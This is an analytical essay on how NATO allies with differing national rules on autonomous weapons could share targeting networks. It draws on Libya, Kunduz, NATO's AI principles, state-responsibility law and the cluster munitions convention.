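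Norway was one of eight countries that attacked ground targets in Libya in 2011. Its aircraft dropped 588 bombs, about a tenth of the bombing while they were deployed, according to its official inquiry, Libya-utvalget's *Evaluering av norsk deltakelse i Libya-operasjonene i 2011*. Grete Faremo, then defence minister, told reporters that Norway could use the red card to keep its fighters out of a mission if, for example, the risk to civilians was too great, according to the Atlantic Council. Yet Norway had little say in where the bombs should fall, according to Science Norway's *Norwegian Air Force left decisions to others in Libya*. Both accounts can be true because a red card lets a government refuse a target, but not choose targets or stop another country from bombing the one it refused.

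A red card holder also needs good information. In June 2015 Dutch aircraft bombed an Islamic State bomb factory in Hawija, Iraq, and the explosion killed at least 70 civilians. The Netherlands had a red card holder in the coalition's headquarters, but the Dutch relied heavily on American information about the target and its surroundings.

In the campaign over Libya, countries already shared the work of single attacks. Phinney reports that American Predator drones regularly marked targets with a laser for foreign jets. A pilot still released the bomb and could change course. In one case, a crew member steered a laser-guided bomb away because a civilian was approaching.

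On 4 September 2009, a German colonel near Kunduz, Afghanistan, ordered two American jets to bomb two fuel tankers that the Taliban had stolen. He had obtained the jets by reporting that troops were in contact with the enemy, although none were. The American crews suggested flying low first to scatter the crowd around the tankers, but he refused. The bombs killed dozens of civilians, and Germany later paid the families of 91 people. A person was involved at every step, and the American crews questioned the order, but they could not check the German account of the situation on the ground.

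### What machine speed and shared networks change

In Libya, NATO flew around 45 strike sorties a day, roughly one every half hour, and a red card holder could keep up. Software that proposes 60 targets an hour would reach the same number in 45 minutes.

Oktenli (2026), in *The Alliance Has No Common Answer To A Machine-Speed Question*, argues that NATO has made its members' machines work together without settling whose authority they act under. Oktenli imagines three allies on one network. The first requires a person to authorise every attack, the second allows autonomous attacks within a pre-approved area, and the third treats the same action as routine self-defence. If a sensor from one country, a network setting from another and a weapon from a third contribute to one attack, responsibility could plausibly fall on the state whose weapon struck, the state whose data cued it, or the commander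 whose configuration set the threshold for attacking, and nobody has decided in advance which. The first ally may learn only afterwards that it took part in a strike its own rules would have forbidden.

According to Oktenli, a coalition commander may not have time to resolve differences between allies' rules, because autonomous attack is meant to run faster than a commander can deliberate. Oktenli adds that NATO's targeting doctrine still assumes a phased process in which a commander decides at each main point.

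That answer is strongest for missile defence, where a crew may have only seconds. It is weaker for a drone that spends ten minutes flying to a search area, because someone had those ten minutes, and probably days, to choose its settings. A machine applies whatever threshold someone loaded, so it doesn't have to choose between two countries' thresholds in the moment. Allies can therefore settle their disagreement when they configure the network. The main danger is that they never discuss it and the software's default applies.

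Oktenli's evidence that allies disagree also needs some correction. The article contrasts the American directive with Germany's 2021 coalition agreement, but that agreement ended when the government that made it left office, and it never required a person to approve each attack. Canada's published rule would have been a better example.

At their 2026 summit in Ankara, NATO's members promised to develop interoperable drones, AI models and a "warfighting cloud", according to ECFR's *NATO’s digital arsenal*. The think tank warns that European forces could become dependent if the shared standards rest on American software. That dependence could extend to the rules on firing, with an American supplier deciding which settings an allied officer can choose from.

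CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes counting a targeting network's software as an autonomous weapon in its own right if it can select targets and direct weapons at them without a person. If Washington adopted that definition, the network might need senior review before American forces used it with allies. The present directive may not require that review for the setting that matters most in a shared attack.

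A shared network also spreads mistakes. Lin-Greenberg (2020), in *Allies and Artificial Intelligence*, points out that an enemy could "poison" the data used to train allied software, and would probably attack the member with the weakest computer security. A model trained on that data might then mislabel civilian buildings for every country that used it.

### Ten drones under four rule books

Ukraine reportedly sent ten drones to attack whatever they found, with nobody able to watch or recall them. A hypothetical NATO brigade repeating that attack is a useful test of how allies' different rules work together. A German reconnaissance aircraft reports soldiers in a wood. A British officer at headquarters sets the search area, the flight time and how confident the software must be before a drone attacks. The brigade's French commander gives the order, and an American unit launches the drones.

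| Country and role | What its texts settle | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| United States, launches | The drones are autonomous weapons and need senior review or a waiver. They must finish within the intended time and area or stop, since they cannot ask | Whether the reviewers would approve them; how large the area may be; whether a British officer's choices can supply the "appropriate" human judgment |
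| United Kingdom, sets the limits | Some human involvement is compulsory, and limits set before launch can provide it | Whether these limits are enough in this context; how JSP 936 applies to a British officer who configures another country's weapon |
| France, commands | The drones are not SALA unless they can change their own limits | Whether an order to attack whatever is in the wood gives them a proper mission frame; whether the conditions for SALIA apply to a foreign weapon under French command |
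| Germany, finds the soldiers | No public text clearly forbids the contribution | Whether the old refusal of weapons "completely" outside human control still holds; whether it ever covered data for an ally's weapon |

The American directive settles the most questions: which category the drones fall into, what approval they need and when they must stop. An American unit that launched them without approval would violate the directive even if the French commander had ordered the launch.

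The French conditions may be the hardest to satisfy in practice. The ethics committee expects the command to have assessed the situation and to give the machine an objective and constraints. The order "Destroy the mortar crews in this wood before six o'clock" might meet these conditions, but "Attack whatever you find" seems closer to leaving the assessment to the drones. However, the committee's opinion is advisory and concerns weapons in French service.

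Germany's reported 2022 condition for armed drones requires a human decision on every use of a weapon. If the condition covers loitering munitions, it would forbid German soldiers from launching the drones in this attack. But it does not obviously apply to a German aircraft that only reports what it sees.

Oktenli is right that no single rule book covers the attack, but this is mostly because each government wrote its rules mainly for weapons that its own forces develop or fire. Speed is only a small part of the reason. Apart from the law of war, none of the four governments has published a rule on how far it may help an ally's autonomous weapon find its target.

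The law of war applies to all four countries in much the same way. Whether these drones can recognise wounded or surrendering soldiers, and which of the four has tested this, are still open factual questions.

### NATO's six principles and its autonomy plan

NATO does have common texts on military AI. Its defence ministers adopted six principles of responsible use in October 2021, as part of the alliance's first AI strategy:

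- **Lawfulness:** allies develop and use AI in accordance with national and international law.
- **Responsibility and accountability:** people use appropriate judgment and care, and clear human responsibility applies.
- **Explainability and traceability:** people can understand a system well enough and trace how it was built and used.
- **Reliability:** a system has well-defined uses, and its makers test it for them.
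- **Governability:** people can interact with the system appropriately, detect unintended consequences and disengage or deactivate it if it misbehaves.
- **Bias mitigation:** allies take steps to reduce unintended bias in systems and data.

A year later the ministers adopted an Autonomy Implementation Plan to help members develop autonomous systems responsibly and make them work together. They also set up a review board to turn the principles into practical standards.

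Neither text sets a threshold for attack. The phrase "appropriate judgment" lets each member decide how much judgment is required, as the American directive does. The lawfulness principle refers to national law, which differs between members. The governability principle calls for a way to deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways, but it does not require a link to an operator throughout the flight. All four countries in the brigade could endorse the principles and still disagree about whether to launch the drones.

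Before the principles existed, Hill warned that although the allies' national strategies already used similar words, governments might not agree on how to apply them to a specific military use.

NATO kept its principles vague because it decides by consensus. A text requiring a person to approve each target would have contradicted American policy, and several European parliaments would have found it hard to accept one that allowed attacks without such approval. The principles still help with procurement. For example, a German engineer who receives an American targeting model can cite them when asking for its test records, since both governments committed to them.

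### When a country answers for an ally's attack

Under international law, a state that aids or assists another in an unlawful act is responsible for doing so if it knows the circumstances of the act and the act would also be unlawful if the assisting state committed it. The UN's International Law Commission set out this rule in 2001, in Article 16 of its articles on state responsibility, and the International Court of Justice has treated it as customary law. According to the commission's commentary, the state must also give the aid with a view to facilitating the act. Lawyers disagree about whether this requires an intention to help break the law or whether near-certain knowledge is enough.

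Suppose a drone in the brigade's attack kills a soldier who is plainly surrendering, and Germany supplied the report that sent the drones to the wood. Germany is probably not responsible under Article 16 if it reasonably believed that the drones could recognise a surrender. The case against Germany would be much stronger if its officers had read test results showing that the drones could not, and expected soldiers in the wood to surrender. It would be stronger still if Germany kept supplying targets after the first such killing.

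If the attack was lawful but went against a policy that a German government had promised its voters, Germany would not have assisted an unlawful act. The government would have to answer to the Bundestag, not to an international court.

Article 16 concerns help with another country's act. A country can also be responsible for what its own officers do, which may matter more on a shared network. The French commander ordered the attack and the British officer chose the settings, so both countries took part directly. After Kunduz, victims' relatives sued Germany, although American aircraft had dropped the bombs. German courts rejected their claims for compensation, and in 2021 the European Court of Human Rights found that Germany had investigated the strike adequately.

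The responsibility of individuals is less settled. According to Just Security, if a tank formation broke up and a swarm then searched for its tanks and attacked unlawfully, it is unclear whether or how the commander who approved the original target would be responsible. With three countries involved, a prosecutor would also need records from all of them.

The Geneva Conventions may require more, because their first article obliges states to "ensure respect" for the conventions. The ICRC interprets this as a duty to avoid helping a partner that is likely to violate them and to try to prevent violations. The United States does not accept the broadest version of that interpretation.

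### How the cluster munitions convention handles the same problem

Some countries have already had to fight beside allies who use weapons they themselves have banned. The Convention on Cluster Munitions forbids its members to use cluster munitions or to assist anyone else in using them. The United States never joined. On its own, the ban on assistance might have made it risky for a British or German officer to serve in any headquarters with Americans.

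Article 21 of the Convention on Cluster Munitions allows members to take part in military operations with states outside the convention, even if those states might use cluster munitions. Members must tell these partners about their obligations under the convention and make their best efforts to discourage use. A member still may not use, acquire, stockpile or transfer the weapons itself, or expressly request their use when the choice of munition is "within its exclusive control".

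A German officer may therefore ask an American battery to stop an armoured column and let the Americans choose the shell, but may not ask for cluster shells when Germany alone controls the choice of shell.

Members of the Convention on Cluster Munitions disagree about how much Article 21 lets them do in joint operations with non-members. Canada's 2014 statute lets Canadians in these operations direct or authorise activities that may involve a non-member's use of cluster munitions. Critics of the law, including Human Rights Watch, think the ban on assistance still applies during joint operations and that Article 21 protects members from liability only for taking part.

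The Mine Ban Treaty has no article on joint operations with states outside it. Australia, Canada and Britain, among others, declared on joining that merely taking part in such operations would not be forbidden assistance. Those declarations matter more now that five allies on NATO's eastern flank have left the treaty. If Lithuania lays anti-personnel mines, it breaks no treaty, so Germany would probably not be responsible under Article 16 of the International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility if a German battalion helped. Germany could still violate the Mine Ban Treaty's ban on assistance.

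If some allies joined a treaty on autonomous weapons and the United States stayed out, those allies would need something like Article 21 of the Convention on Cluster Munitions. Its limit on requests would be hard to copy, because it applies only when a member has "exclusive control" over the choice of weapon. On a shared network, an officer may ask for an attack on a column, and software may assign it to a searching munition because that munition is closest. No member then has exclusive control over the choice, so the limit would hardly ever apply. A better version would depend on who authorised the software to assign such munitions.

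### Could machines compare the rules themselves?

In *Allied Autonomy Is Creating a New Seam in Extended Deterrence*, Oktenli proposes that each state declare its threshold in machine-readable form before the allies field a shared system. The system would apply the strictest declared threshold by default and log which one it applied. Allies would also rehearse disagreements in exercises. Oktenli describes such steps as formalising what alliance staffs already negotiate informally and under time pressure.

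Geopolitical Monitor's *A Question no Data Standard can Answer* describes a similar scheme in more detail. Each country publishes a profile listing the levels of autonomy it accepts, such as defensive interception only or supervised attack. Software finds the highest level that every participant accepts and makes it the ceiling. It recalculates the ceiling whenever a country joins, changes its profile or moves from a patrol to open fighting.

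The main advantage of these schemes is that governments would have to say whether a person must approve each target, a question their public texts avoid. Britain could not answer with "context-appropriate human involvement". Governments might refuse to answer for the same reason, and American officials have said their own standard is deliberately flexible. Outsiders who answer for governments can easily get it wrong. Geopolitical Monitor describes Britain as keeping a person in or on the loop for lethal decisions, although the 2022 British policy also accepts limits set before launch.

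Allies cannot always find a single strictest rule to follow. Numerical limits are easy to combine. If one country lets a drone search for 40 minutes and another allows 20, the limit is 20. But one ally might forbid autonomous attacks on people without requiring supervision, while another requires supervision but allows people as targets. Neither rule is stricter, so the system would have to apply both. Two rules together can also rule out a mission. If one country requires a drone to destroy itself when it loses its link, and another forbids self-destruction over villages, a drone that loses its link over a village would have to break one of the rules. It therefore cannot safely fly over a village where the enemy might jam it.

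A default to the strictest rule would also give a caveat more force than it has now. Geopolitical Monitor compares its ceiling to NATO's practice, saying that the rules for a NATO operation reflect what all members are willing to do. In Libya, though, a Norwegian red card grounded only Norwegian aircraft, and the other allies could still strike. Under the proposed default, one country's limit would bind every weapon on the shared system. If Canada's rule means what it appears to mean, every other ship in a group could have to take its guns out of automatic mode when one Canadian frigate joined.

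Geopolitical Monitor's proposal avoids that result by treating defence separately. Any one country could authorise the interception of a confirmed incoming threat. An attack on a category of targets that the coalition had vetted in advance would need cryptographic signatures from an agreed number of members, perhaps two out of four, and an attack on anything else could need signatures from all of them. This is sensible, but the safety of the defensive exception depends on how reliably the software classifies threats. In 2003 a Patriot crew shot down a British Tornado that it believed was an incoming missile.

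Requiring only two of the four countries to sign would also weaken the red card. The two that did not sign would have accepted that type of attack beforehand but might object to this particular target. They would need a separate right to withhold their own sensors and weapons.

#### Speed

A computer can compare four profiles in a fraction of a second, so the delay comes from meeting the strictest profile's requirements. If that profile requires a person to approve each target, and twenty munitions find twenty targets within five minutes, two officers who each spend one minute per target can approve ten in that time, and the other ten have to be reviewed later, if they haven't escaped.

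Small Wars Journal describes a similar choice for Washington between speeding up its autonomous weapons and keeping people closely involved, which would better preserve its ability to work with allies. If the shared system defaulted to the strictest rule, the United States would have to keep people closely involved whenever it used the system. American commanders would then have a reason to keep their fastest weapons off it. If they did, the cautious allies would not see the attacks that worry them.

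NATO has dealt with a shortage of time before by making decisions earlier. Lin-Greenberg recounts that in 1978 the alliance cut its estimate of how long the Warsaw Pact needed to prepare an attack from 30 days to 14, which left allied governments four days to deliberate instead of a week. NATO gave its senior commanders more authority to order defensive measures on their own. It later considered letting lower-level commanders launch interceptors against ballistic missiles under rules agreed in advance. Lin-Greenberg notes that a junior commander may then use force in a way the governments did not want, or be deceived by an enemy. A similar arrangement could work for searching munitions if the council approved narrow classes of target and set an expiry date, whereas a general authorisation would give up much more of the governments' control.

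Losing the link causes further delay. Under Geopolitical Monitor's design, a weapon that cannot confirm the coalition's consent falls back to the most conservative limit its existing permission allows. When the link returns, the weapon regains its former authority only after the members authorise it again. This protects the cautious members but also gives an enemy another reason to jam the link, because jamming would reduce what the whole coalition may do.

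#### Secrecy

Governments keep their rules of engagement secret so that enemies cannot exploit them. An enemy who learned that a coalition's drones never attack within 200 metres of a school could protect its launchers by parking them near schools. Allies would have to keep their declared thresholds inside the coalition, and a leak becomes more likely as the coalition grows.

A cryptographic technique called secure multiparty computation could help. It lets several parties compute a joint result without showing one another their inputs, and Lin-Greenberg suggests it for sharing intelligence. In principle it could also find the lowest of four allies' time limits without revealing whose it was, although in a coalition that small the others could probably guess.

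The log raises the same problem. Geopolitical Monitor proposes that each country keep its own records and publish only a hash of each entry, a short code calculated from the entry that would no longer match if anyone changed it. Partners could confirm that the records had not been altered, but they could not read them, and a hash does not show that an entry was true when someone wrote it. An inquiry into a strike like the one at Kunduz would still need governments to open their files.

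Governments also have a legal reason to avoid a shared register. A state's responsibility for aiding another's unlawful act depends on what it knew, and the register would show what each partner knew about the others' limits. A cautious government might prefer not to have that record. Officials' lawyers will think of this, though it is a poor reason to reject the proposal.

#### Rehearsal

Exercises would be the easiest part to try. Allied navies tested large numbers of uncrewed systems together off Portugal in September 2025, during the REPMUS and Dynamic Messenger exercises. NATO's annual CWIX trials in Poland check whether members' command systems can exchange data. Public accounts focus on whether the equipment connects and works. If allies rehearsed a clash between their national rules on firing in 2025 or 2026, they do not appear to have published the results.

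The staff of a multinational brigade could rehearse the attack on the wood without real weapons, with one government tightening its limits halfway through the flight. They would learn who notices the change, who has the power to alter the drones' settings and whether the drones can still receive the new ones.

### Giving each country its own tasks or area

The older solution is to keep forces with different rules apart. A cautious ally can fly reconnaissance or guard bases while others attack. Over Libya, for example, Sweden supplied only reconnaissance aircraft. Each country can also take its own area, as in Afghanistan. Countries then don't have to reveal their thresholds, and one country's caveats don't slow the others down.

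Giving each ally its own sector works less well for drones than for infantry. At 100 km/h a drone crosses a sector 10 km wide in six minutes, and a target may cross the boundary too. An enemy that knows which sector has the strictest rules can put its launchers there. The host country may also object. Lin-Greenberg cites a survey in which 72% of Germans and 74% of South Koreans opposed lethal autonomous weapons, compared with 52% of Americans, and suggests that the German or South Korean government might oppose an ally using them on its territory.

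Dividing tasks can cause resentment. In the 1999 air war over Kosovo, few allies had enough precision-guided weapons, so a handful of countries did most of the bombing. If autonomous weapons become as important, the countries that use them will do more of the fighting and may expect more say over it.

Allies that divide up the tasks also still share data over the network. If Germany only flies reconnaissance, its pictures may still cue an American drone a few seconds later. To control that use, Germany would have to attach a condition to the data, for example that no autonomous weapon may use it without a person's approval, and the network would have to enforce the condition. The allies would then need a small part of Oktenli's scheme, because each sensor report would have to carry a machine-readable label. Such a label is much easier to agree on than a complete national profile.

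The Libyan campaign suggests a way to combine the two approaches. Phinney describes a "restricted fire line" on the map. On one side, aircrews could attack within their rules of engagement without asking, and on the other, the air headquarters had to approve each target. A coalition could draw a similar line for autonomous weapons. Beyond it, in an area that planners had good reason to think was empty of civilians, countries whose rules allowed searching munitions could use them. On the near side, a person would approve every target, whichever country fired. Every member could know where the line was without knowing the others' secret rules. The line would have to move as the front and the civilians moved, and a munition already in the air with no radio link would still use the old one.
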